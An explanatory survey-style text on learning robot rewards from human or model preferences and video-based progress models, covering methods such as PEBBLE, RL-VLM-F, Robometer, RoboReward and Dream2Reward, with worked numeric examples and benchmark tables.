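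Bıyık, Palan and colleagues identify a flaw in the formula in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). The formula favours questions whose answers are hard to predict, and nothing is harder to predict than a choice between two identical trajectories. Such a question maximises the volume removed but provides no information. They argue that volume removal works only because the optimiser usually gets stuck before finding this solution. Even when the trajectories differ, they may be so alike that the person has to guess.

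Their alternative maximises the information gain,

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(q \mid \omega)\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how uncertain the algorithm is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the person would be, given their actual preferences. The best questions are hard for the algorithm to predict and easy for the person to answer.

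A household robot has to carry plates past a vase. Its owner is equally likely to be cautious and want it to keep its distance from the vase, or impatient and want it to take the shortest route. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the owner's preferred route is better by 0.1 points in the first question below and by 3 points in the second.

| Distances from the vase | Cautious owner picks the wider route | Impatient owner picks the wider route | Expected volume removed | Information gain |
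|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm or 31 cm | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.5 | 0.002 bits |
| 10 cm or 60 cm | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.5 | 0.72 bits |

In both questions, the two answers are equally likely overall, so volume removal rates the questions equally. If the owner picks the wider route in the second question, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50 to 95.3 percent. Reaching the same confidence with questions like the first would take about 600 answers on average.

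Information gain can also be used to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the person's time from each question's information gain. They prove that, for a method that chooses questions by information gain, it is optimal to stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. In the example, asking the second question again would add only 0.16 bits, even if the owner's two answers were independent. If the penalty is 0.2 bits per question, the robot should stop after the first answer.

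In simulation, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues also tested both methods with people and a physical Fetch robot, and participants reported that the information-gain questions were easier to answer.

Both methods need a reward model with usable uncertainty estimates, so that the algorithm can identify which answers would change its predictions. These estimates are easier to get from a model with a handful of weights than from a neural network. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction. Christiano and colleagues' ensemble is a cruder substitute, and on some tasks choosing questions by how much its members disagreed worked worse than choosing them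 at random.

Other sources of information can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) combines comparisons with demonstrations, because good demonstrations are hard to get and learning from comparisons alone is slow. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about individual features of the behaviour. In a laboratory study of driving style, participants preferred driving learned with these added questions to driving learned from comparisons alone.

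People differ in how they want a car to drive or a household robot to behave, so pooling everyone's labels can fail. If half of all passengers prefer a large gap to the car in front and half prefer a small one, the best-fitting reward model gives both gaps the same reward, even though every passenger cares about the gap. Learning a separate reward for each person avoids this, but each person must then supply all the labels for their own reward, which makes well-chosen questions even more important.

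### When the reward changes during training

The reward model changes while the policy is learning from it, because new comparisons keep arriving. Christiano and colleagues handled this by using on-policy algorithms, which learn only from recent behaviour and so use mostly recent rewards. These algorithms need a lot of experience because they discard it after use. Off-policy algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it, so they need far less, but the buffer still holds rewards from earlier versions of the reward model.

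Suppose an early reward model gives a walking robot 1 point for lunging forward, because lunging looks like progress. After training on more comparisons, the updated model gives lunging −1. If 80 percent of the lunges in the buffer still carry the old reward, their average reward is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$. A value function trained by least squares on the stored rewards learns something close to this average, so it continues to favour lunging.

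*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by recalculating every reward in the buffer each time the reward model changes. In the example, all the lunges then have a reward of −1. The recalculation takes one pass of the reward model over the stored data and no new practice. The value function still has to unlearn its old predictions, so training is still easier if successive reward models give broadly similar rewards.

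In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues also let the policy explore without a task before asking people to compare any behaviour. They reward it for reaching states far from those it has already visited. An untrained policy mostly twitches, and people can't say much about which of two twitches is better. Exploring first gives them more varied behaviour to compare.

In tests with simulated answers, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons to match its own off-policy algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Christiano and colleagues' method, reimplemented with PPO, didn't match PPO trained on the true reward, even with more comparisons. When PEBBLE was used to train a four-legged robot to walk, relabelling the buffer greatly improved performance, and the initial exploration improved it further.

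The researchers in both studies also taught robots new behaviours through their own choices:

| Behaviour | Study | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper does backflips | Christiano and colleagues | 900 |
| Half-Cheetah runs on one leg | Christiano and colleagues | 800 |
| Hopper does a backflip | Lee and colleagues | 50 |
| A four-legged robot waves a front leg | Lee and colleagues | 200 |
| Walker walks on both legs | Lee and colleagues | 200 |

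The drop from 900 to 50 for the backflip is large, but the studies didn't measure the quality of the flips in a comparable way. The experiment in the last row corrected a fault in a hand-written reward. When Lee and colleagues trained the two-legged Walker on the benchmark's own reward function, it got the maximum score while using only one leg.

PEBBLE usually selects pairs in which the reward model gives each clip a roughly even chance of being preferred. Bıyık and colleagues' argument suggests that people can't tell the clips apart in many of these pairs. The tests with simulated answers couldn't reveal this problem, because the simulated teacher always chose the clip with the higher true reward, however small the difference. Choosing pairs this way worked better than choosing them at random on the four-legged robot, but no better on two simpler tasks.

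### Replacing the person with a vision-language model

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps PEBBLE's training method but replaces the human labeller with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The system picks two images at random from those the policy has produced and asks the model to describe how well each one achieves a goal stated in text. A second prompt asks the model to use this analysis to choose an image or answer "no difference". The system discards pairs marked "no difference" and trains a reward model on the remaining choices.

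*RL-VLM-F* tested its method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, straightening a rope and folding a cloth. On every task except folding the cloth, its policy did at least as well as one trained on comparisons computed from the true reward. It did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. The benchmark's reward for that task also includes points for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary, whereas the text goal included only the distance between the cube and the hole.

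Asking the same model for comparisons also worked better than asking it for scores from 0 to 1. In the drawer task, most scores were 0, and the reward model trained on them seems to have learned to predict 0 for everything. A comparison can still identify the better of two poor attempts. In their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), Zhang, Wu and colleagues likewise say that models are usually more reliable at comparing than at assigning absolute scores, but that comparisons define progress only relative to other behaviour.

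The vision-language model's choices were right more often than wrong on every task, and accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. But the learned rewards were noisy. During a successful attempt at each of three tasks, they had many false peaks, and in the sweeping task the highest reward didn't come at the point of greatest progress. In the three tasks with a robot arm, Wang and colleagues also made the robot invisible to focus the labeller on the object, which made labelling easier than it would be with a physical robot.

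A model can label pairs continuously, which relaxes the limit on the number of labels. But a single image can't show whether a movement was smooth or a driver braked too late. Christiano and colleagues and Lee and colleagues found that comparisons of clips, whether made by people or simulated, worked better than comparisons of single moments. The text goal also has to include everything that matters. A person who sees Walker hopping on one leg can object even if the instructions didn't mention it. A vision-language model may detect the hopping too, but it can't account for how a particular owner likes plates to be carried unless someone specifies it.

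A tired person's random mistakes largely average out over many labels, but if a vision-language model consistently misreads images from a certain camera angle, it will repeat the mistake each time it labels them. Wang and colleagues warn that the learned policy may inherit the model's biases, and recommend examining its behaviour before using it where safety matters. Their results don't show how the model compares with human labellers, because their experiments compared it with a programmed reward function that made no mistakes.

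### Training the policy directly on comparisons

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) also removes the reward model, training policies directly on a vision-language model's preferences. DPO similarly trains language models directly on preferences. This approach is attractive for large pretrained robot policies because, in principle, it needs only recorded behaviour and a training run much like the one that produced the policy.

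Applying DPO itself to robot clips raises a difficulty that language models don't have. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so the term that depends on the prompt cancels. Two robot clips often start in different situations. If each action has a certain outcome and later rewards are not discounted, the counterpart of the DPO formula for a clip from state $s_1$ to state $s_{k+1}$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} r(s_t, a_t) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_1) - V(s_{k+1}),$$

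where $\pi$ is the best policy under the KL penalty and $V$ is its value function, with the penalty included. The two values cancel only if the clips start from equally good states and end in equally good ones. Otherwise, a clip can win because the robot was already holding the towel when it began, and training that ignores $V$ will give the credit to the robot's actions.

Comparing complete attempts from the same starting position avoids the problem, because no reward remains to be earned when an attempt ends. But complete attempts take longer to watch than two-second clips, so a person can label fewer of them in an hour. The trained policy can help by scoring attempts that nobody has compared. If these are complete and start from the same position, $\beta$ times the sum of the policy's log ratios estimates the total reward, apart from a constant.

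## Judging success and progress in robot tasks from video

In a simulator, a program can read the position of every object, so checking whether a cup is on a tray takes one line of code. A physical robot can measure the angles of its joints, but it sees the cup only as pixels in a camera image. Engineers can add sensors for one task, or a person can watch every attempt and label it, but both are slow. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboReward* that the lack of accurate rewards has severely limited reinforcement learning on real robots.

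Researchers have therefore trained networks to score a video of an attempt against a written instruction. Many of these networks are meant to work on tasks and robots that were not in their training data, whereas the reward models in the previous section each learned a single task.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) note in *ROBOMETER* that their model can't sense contact forces from video, so it may miss a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

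### Four ways to score a spilled cup

Suppose the instruction is to put a full cup of water on a tray. The robot grasps the cup, carries it halfway, spills the water, and then sets the empty cup on the tray. A success detector says at each moment whether the task is complete, a progress model estimates how far it has advanced, and a third kind of model estimates only the latest change. With invented numbers, their outputs might be:

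| Moment | Complete? | Progress | Change in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot grasps the cup | No | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| It carries the cup halfway | No | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| It spills the water | No | Unclear | Negative |
| It sets the empty cup on the tray | No | Unclear | Unclear |

A fourth kind of model compares whole attempts. It should rank this attempt below one that delivers a full cup and above one that also smashes the cup.

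When a robot spills a cup it is carrying to a tray, its progress becomes hard to define. Progress describes a position along a successful attempt, and no successful attempt includes an empty cup and a puddle. *Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about spilled liquids and dropped objects. One could defend a score of 0, because someone has to refill the cup, or 0.6, because the cup is still halfway to the tray. Comparing attempts avoids having to choose a score. A success detector avoids this too, but it gives the spill the same verdict as an attempt in which the robot never moved.

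A model that predicts changes in progress can identify the spill as a setback without placing it on a scale. But calculating total progress requires adding up the predicted changes, and their errors add up too. If each predicted change is 0.01 too high, the total after 100 steps is too high by 1, the full width of the scale.

### Elapsed time as a label

Successful demonstrations are plentiful, so many progress models take their labels from the clock. In a successful recording of $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label

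$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}.$$

Labeling each frame by the fraction of the demonstration that has elapsed requires no human annotation and is roughly right for a smooth, steady movement, but it goes wrong when the robot pauses. A robot that stands still for three seconds of a ten-second demonstration produces nearly identical images with labels ranging from, say, 0.4 to 0.7. A network trained with squared error would predict about 0.55 for all of them.

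Retries and undone work are worse, because the label rises while the robot makes no progress or moves further from finishing the task. For example, the label rises when the robot closes its gripper on air and has to try again, and also when it drops the cup and has to pick it up again.

Repeated steps cause a different problem. In their survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues note that when a robot has to move several objects, picking up the second can look almost the same as picking up the first. A model given only the current image or a short stretch of video may give both the same score.

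Operators often let the camera run after the task is done. To account for this, Liang and colleagues watched ten recordings from each data source and marked when the task was finished. They then set one cut-off per source, typically at 80 to 95 percent of a recording's length, and treated all later frames as showing a completed task. Where a source's recordings ended too differently for a single cut-off, they used that source only for comparing attempts.

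Dividing a task into stages corrects some of these errors. SARM, a progress model for long tasks, uses annotated stages so that a slow grasp and a fast one end at the same progress value. But someone has to define and mark the stages of each task, and the progress labels between two marks usually still rise steadily with time.

### Adding failures to the training data

If progress labels are based on elapsed time, a network can fit them by estimating how long the video has been running, without learning to recognize progress in the task. This shortcut works less well when the training data includes examples where time passes but progress doesn't increase.

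ReWiND, a reward model from 2025, creates examples of failure by rewinding successful videos. A clip might show frames 1 to 8 and then frames 7, 6, 5 and 4, with progress labels that fall as the video runs backwards. This needs no new recordings, but the failures are artificial. For example, a reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the robot lowering the cup gently, never dropping it. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds that reversed video can be physically implausible and doesn't necessarily show how real mistakes and recoveries happen.

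A second method keeps the video and changes the instruction. Lee and colleagues had a vision-language model describe a successful recording, then had a language model propose other instructions that it would fulfil only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short to get unfinished attempts. A model checked all the examples against a fixed scale, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion, and rejected those that didn't fit.

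They trained RoboReward, a pair of vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 examples. These included recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people score real robots' attempts, so some of the failures were genuine. To test the artificial failures, they retrained the smaller model without some of them and measured its average error in points on the five-point scale:

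| Training data for the 4-billion-parameter model | Error on all test data | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training on this task | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| The same, with changed instructions | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| The same, with changed instructions and shortened videos | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Training without artificial failures made the model worse overall than the untrained one, probably because every example from outside RoboArena had the same label, 5. The real failures helped only on RoboArena's test recordings, which all come from one type of robot.

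### How Robometer is trained

Robometer, which Liang and colleagues released in March 2026, combines time labels with comparisons between attempts. Its training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. About 13 percent come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated.

The network starts as Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, an open vision-language model. It reads an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that the network can't use length as a sign of quality. Liang and colleagues insert a learned marker after each frame of the first video and one more after the end of the second. The network reads from left to right, so its internal state at the third marker depends only on the instruction and the first three frames. Two small added networks turn that state into estimates of progress and success.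 A third uses the state at the final marker, which follows both videos, to predict which attempt was better.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

The network predicts progress as a probability distribution over ten bins between 0 and 1. A label that lies three quarters of the way from one bin's centre to the next becomes a target of 25 percent for the first bin and 75 percent for the second. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the predicted distribution, and the final estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

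The success loss treats the task in each frame as complete or incomplete. It gives extra weight to frames where the task is complete because they are rare, and it excludes frames shortly before completion because their status is often ambiguous.

The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, except that the network takes both videos as input and outputs a single number in place of the difference between two separately computed scores. This lets the network compare the videos directly.

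No person has to choose between the videos, because the way each pair is built determines the answer:

| Pair of videos | Better video | Progress labels if the worse video comes first |
|---|---|---|
| A success and a failure at the same task | The success | None |
| Two different tasks, with the instruction for one of them | The one that matches the instruction | 0 throughout |
| A clip played forwards and the same clip rewound | The forward one | Falling as the clip rewinds |

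The first row lets the model learn from failures that nobody has scored frame by frame, because a failed attempt is worse than a success however much progress it made. In half of the second row's pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so the model can't pick the right one just by recognising a familiar laboratory.

Robometer doesn't use the preference output when it scores a single attempt, but training on comparisons still affects those scores because all three losses train the same underlying network.

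### What the metrics measure

The most common test of a progress model is value order correlation, also called time-order correlation. It measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely the model's scores for a successful video follow the order of the frames. Liang and colleagues calculate it as an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the scores and time, while Wang and colleagues describe it as a rank correlation.

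If a progress model is scored by how well its predictions correlate with time, a model that only reports elapsed time gets a perfect score. An accurate model can score lower if the robot makes a mistake on the way. Suppose the robot drops a cup and recovers, and its true progress over eight frames is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. A model that reports exactly these values has a Pearson correlation with time of only 0.73.

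Kendall's $\tau$ tests whether better attempts get higher final scores. It takes every pair of attempts of different quality and computes

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.64 means that 82 percent of pairs are in the right order. The stopwatch gives every finished video the same final score, so all its pairs are ties and its $\tau$ is 0.

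Several other measures appear in this research:

| Metric | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Time-order correlation | Scores rise during a successful attempt | Whether the model follows the task or the clock |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | Better attempts get higher final scores | How large the differences are, or when an attempt went wrong |
| Mean absolute error | Scores are close to human labels on a stated scale | Whether the errors confuse success with failure |
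| Success–failure gap | Successes score higher on average | How much the two groups overlap |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | How often a random success outscores a random failure | Which cut-off would work on a new task |
| Mutual information with time | How much the scores depend on elapsed time | Whether they depend on the task instead |

All of these metrics assume that the video contains enough information to judge. Zhang and colleagues' survey recommends also testing whether a model can detect when the video lacks that information, for example because the robot's arm hides the object.

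### Following the clock without judging quality

An experiment with RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 robot successes, failures and corrections, gives the clearest evidence that these metrics measure different things. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both Robometer and the original Qwen model on the dataset, either adjusting all the weights or training only a small set of added ones.

| Model | Time-order correlation | Kendall's $\tau$ | Success–failure gap |
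|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, added weights only | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| Qwen, all weights | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.008 |
| Robometer, not fine-tuned on RoboFAC | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.141 |
| Robometer, added weights only | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.271 |
| Robometer, all weights | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.302 |

The fine-tuned Qwen models' scores correlated better with time order than the unadapted Robometer's did, but they hardly distinguished successes from failures, so choosing by time-order correlation alone would have meant picking the wrong model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Qwen models' final scores for successes and failures differed by less than 0.01.

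Robometer's advantage here comes from all of its earlier training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparisons. A separate set of runs does. Liang and colleagues trained versions of the model with parts of the method removed and tested them on recordings from laboratories, camera angles and, in some cases, robots that were new to the model:

| Version | Time-order correlation | Kendall's $\tau$ | Success–failure gap |
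|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

$\tau$ doubles, while time-order correlation barely changes. Comparisons between tasks and with rewound videos produce most of the gain, even without any real failures. Using a Bradley-Terry loss for the comparisons instead lowers $\tau$ from 0.64 to 0.33, so having the network read both videos together also matters.

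In a simulated test, adding comparisons raised $\tau$ from 0.63 to 0.74, and adding failures raised it to 0.92. The failures in both the test and the training data were demonstrations replayed with random noise in the robot's movements. A model may learn to recognise shaky movement in particular, so the smaller gain on real recordings is probably a better guide.

### Robometer and other video judges

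Other models differ in what they see and what they produce. GVL asks an existing vision-language model to estimate progress for each frame, after shuffling the frames so that the model can't simply assign rising numbers. TOPReward asks such a model whether the robot has completed the task and uses the probability of the word "true" as the score. Neither needs any training. VLAC, which also controls robots, learns to compare two frames. Liang and colleagues tested all of them on the same new recordings:

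| Model | Input | Output | Supervision | Time-order correlation | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Shuffled frames, instruction | Progress for each frame | None for this task | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | Video, question about completion | Probability of "true" | None for this task | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| VLAC | Two frames, instruction | Change, from −1 to 1 | Frame order and mismatched examples | 0.17 | 0.08 |
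| ReWiND | Video, instruction | Progress for each frame | Elapsed time, rewound video | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| RoboReward | Video, instruction | Score from 1 to 5 | Human scores, changed instructions, shortened videos | 0.88 | 0.47–0.50 |
| Robometer | One or two videos, instruction | Progress, success and preference | Elapsed time and comparisons | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Robometer's developers ran this comparison and collected the test recordings, so it isn't independent. The paper gives the size of the test set as 976 trajectories in the text but 571 in the appendix. Most of the rows are hard to compare because the models learned from very different amounts of data. ReWiND is an exception, because Liang and colleagues retrained it on Robometer's full dataset. It still couldn't rank attempts, but it is also a much smaller network and didn't start from a pretrained vision-language model.

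In the fairest comparison, Robometer was trained only on RoboReward's data and had a $\tau$ of 0.55, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the two RoboReward models. The training method may explain only part of this modest advantage, because RoboReward's five-point scale produces more ties, and a tie adds nothing to $\tau$.

In RoboReward's own benchmark, models have a simpler task, which is to give a single score from 1 to 5 at the end of an attempt. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings from 14 kinds of robot, after people had checked every label. If all five labels were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2.

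| Model | Rank | Average error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 4 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 22 | 1.61 | 1.44 |

GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-5, so general ability was a poor guide to performance on the benchmark. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh. The general-purpose models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so their successors may do better. The benchmark also somewhat favours RoboReward, because much of its training data and much of the test data were made in the same way, by changing instructions and shortening videos, although no task appears in both. RoboReward's lead over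 GPT-5 mini was larger on RoboArena, where people scored genuine attempts.

The models' errors vary widely between settings, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one group of recordings and 1.37 on another, and the larger RoboReward model's error was 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot. Developers should therefore test a judge on recordings from their own robot and camera before using it.

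### Labels for mistakes and recovery

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues released ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 recordings in which a robot handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. The 263 recordings with mistakes show actual setbacks, which rewound video only imitates, but the robot always recovers and finishes the task.

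Each stage covers a fixed range of progress. Labels normally rise steadily through this range, but during a mistake they fall at the same rate. After the mistake they rise faster, so that they still reach the end of the range by the end of the stage.

Suppose a stage takes progress from 0.2 to 0.6 over 100 frames, and the robot makes a mistake from frame 50 to frame 70. The label is 0.4 when the mistake begins, falls to 0.32 by frame 70, and climbs to 0.6 over the last 30 frames. A label based only on elapsed time would have risen to 0.48 by frame 70.

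How far the progress label falls depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes. Dropping a bottle takes a fraction of a second, so it may lower the label less than a slow, harmless fumble does. Wang and colleagues describe the labels as a proxy for setbacks and recovery.

The progress model REMORA is also designed to distinguish steps that look alike. It keeps a running memory of each camera's images and assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress. If an image could belong to either of two stages, the probabilities may peak at both 0.25 and 0.75. Averaging the peaks would give 0.5, which is wrong for both stages. REMORA instead picks the peak closest to its previous estimate, so an estimate of 0.27 would be followed by 0.25. But a wrong choice can persist for as long as that peak remains.

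Wang and colleagues compared REMORA with SARM, which they trained on the same labels, and with a version of REMORA that takes the median of the distribution instead of choosing a peak. They measured rank correlation with the labels rather than with time, so that a correct decrease raises a model's score.

| Task | Model | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 |
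| Parcels | REMORA with median | 0.011 | 0.999 |
| Parcels | SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| Bottles | REMORA with median | 0.060 | 0.870 |
| Bottles | SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 |

The bottle task is the main test of how the models handle mistakes, because 25 of its 120 test recordings contain one, compared with 1 of 196 for parcels. Choosing a peak nearly halved the error on that task. But REMORA's error was only slightly lower than SARM's, and SARM put the frames in a better order. REMORA's estimates were much smoother on both tasks. Unlike Robometer, all of these models need annotations for each new task. The results cover one robot and two tasks.

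### Scoring movements instead of progress

Dream2Reward, from August 2026, learns only from successful demonstrations. It judges whether each half-second of movement resembles what a successful robot would have done next, so it doesn't need to assign a progress value to a failure such as a spilled cup.

A frozen image encoder turns each camera image into a long list of numbers, called a latent. From the instruction and four recent frames, a second network predicts the latent half a second later in a successful attempt. Let $v$ be the predicted change in the latent and $u$ the change that actually occurred. The model compares their directions and sizes:

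$$s = \cos(u, v) \cdot m, \qquad m = \exp\left(-\left|\log \frac{\|u\|}{\|v\|}\right|\right).$$

The reward is $s - 0.3(1 - m)$, limited to the range from −1 to 1. Some simple cases show how it works:

| Actual change compared with the prediction | $\cos(u,v)$ | $m$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right direction, half as large | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Right direction, twice as large | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
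| Almost none | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Opposite direction, same size | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A robot that stalls near its goal gets a negative reward, whereas a progress model may keep giving it a high score. The reward can also rise again as soon as the robot starts to recover.

The method has trouble when the robot must wait to succeed, because the predicted change is then close to zero and its direction may be mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small error in the predicted change can alter $s$ by at most $3/\ell$ times that error, where $\ell$ is a lower limit on the size of the predicted change. As $\ell$ approaches zero, this bound grows without limit and no longer guarantees anything useful.

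A local score also doesn't measure whether the task is complete. After the spill, a robot might still earn high rewards for carrying the empty cup smoothly to the tray.

Zhang and colleagues tested Dream2Reward and Robometer on 400 recordings of real robots, using each model's average score over an attempt to separate successes from failures. Dream2Reward's AUC was 0.95, slightly above Robometer's 0.93. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, while a robot policy produced all 166 failures. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising the smoother movements of a human operator. Averaging also puts a progress model at a disadvantage, because a slow success spends more time at low scores than a fast one.

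On RoboArena recordings, the mutual information between score and elapsed time was 0.011 for Dream2Reward and 0.083 for Robometer. Random scores would also give a value close to 0, so a low value is useful only if the model also responds to the quality of the attempt. In poorly rated attempts, Dream2Reward scored 75 percent of steps below its usual level for the task, compared with 41 percent for Robometer.

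## Training robots with a learned reward

A progress model estimates how far a task has advanced, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for each step or each attempt. Using the robot's current progress as the reward at every step goes wrong even when the progress estimates are perfect.

### Turning progress into a reward

Suppose a robot carries a cup nine tenths of the way to a tray in ten equal steps. It can then set the cup down on step 11, which ends the attempt, or hover until the time limit at step 100. Ignoring discounting, three payment rules give these totals:

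| Reward at each step | Finishes on step 11 | Hovers until step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress | 5.95 | 85.95 |
| Change in progress | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Current progress minus 1, or just progress on the step that succeeds | −4.05 | −14.05 |

Under the first rule, hovering earns 14 times as much as finishing, so a good learning algorithm will teach the robot to hover.

The second rule removes this incentive because the changes add up to final progress minus initial progress, $\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t) = p_T - p_0$, however long the attempt lasts. Dropping the cup and picking it up again also adds no reward, since the fall in progress cancels the later rise.

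Liang and colleagues used the third rule to train real robots with Robometer, their progress model. Every step before success has a reward of zero or less, so the robot gets the highest total reward by finishing soon.

Rewarding the change in estimated progress also has two weaknesses. First, the change is noisy. If progress rises by 0.01 per step and each estimate has an independent error of about 0.05, the error in the difference is about 0.07, seven times the signal. Second, this reward can make the robot too cautious. Suppose setting the cup down works 80 percent of the time and otherwise reduces progress to 0.3. The expected final progress is then $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$, which is less than the 0.9 for hovering. A separate reward for completing the task corrects this.

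Potential-based shaping combines the two kinds of reward without changing which policy is best. It adds to the task reward a payment for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the estimated progress and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes a reward one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. If $\Phi$ counts as zero once the attempt is over, the discounted payments of any attempt add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Here are two attempts with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a task reward of 1 for finishing:

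| | Finishes in two steps | Waits a step, then finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress before each step | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 |
| Shaping payments | 0.34, −0.60 | 0.34, −0.06, −0.60 |
| Discounted sum of the payments | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Discounted task reward | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Waiting reduces the return by 0.09 with or without the shaping. The shaping rewards only give the robot earlier feedback that its first step was a good one. The argument holds for any function $\Phi$, so a poor progress model can slow learning down but can't change which policy is best under the task reward. Shaping doesn't correct errors in the task reward itself, so the robot can still learn the wrong behavior if that reward also comes from a learned model that mistakes failures for successes.

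A model that predicts changes directly loses this protection too, because its predictions need not cancel. If it gives +0.3 for lifting a cup and −0.2 for lowering it, the robot can gain 0.1 per cycle by moving the cup up and down. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests a coarser version, which gives +1 if the current camera image looks closer to the goal than an earlier one and −1 if it looks further away. Under that rule, a robot gets more reward for approaching the goal in 50 small steps than in 10 large ones.

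Giving a single reward at the end of each attempt avoids most of these problems, but the robot then has to work out which of its actions mattered. Lee and colleagues, who built the RoboReward models, compared three learned end-of-attempt rewards on three simulated tasks: success or failure, progress from 0 to 1, and progress in five levels. Both progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's true success signal, while the learned success-or-failure reward worked much worse. A likely reason is that mistaking a near miss for a success changes the reward by only one level on a five-level scale, but by the full amount on a binary one.

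In the same simulations, reward models with a smaller average error on held-out recordings also tended to produce better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Most of the models were checkpoints from different stages of one training process, so accuracy may not predict results as well for reward models of different designs. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey of progress models that an accurate model may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot, and that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully. The hovering robot is an example of the first problem.

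### Training on a physical robot

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve π0, a pretrained policy that turns random noise and a camera image into a short sequence of arm movements. Different noise leads to different movements. They used an algorithm called diffusion steering, which leaves π0 unchanged and trains a small second policy to choose the noise. This makes learning fast, but the robot can only make movements that π0 can already produce.

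In each attempt, the steering policy chooses the noise, π0 produces the movements, and the robot carries out eight of them before the policy chooses again. Robometer estimates the probability that the task is complete. If this estimate exceeds 0.6, the software records a success and ends the attempt. Otherwise, the attempt stops after 240 steps. A person puts the objects back, and the steering policy trains on the stored experience before the next attempt. Robometer adds the progress rewards after the experience is stored, so the robot doesn't have to wait for them.

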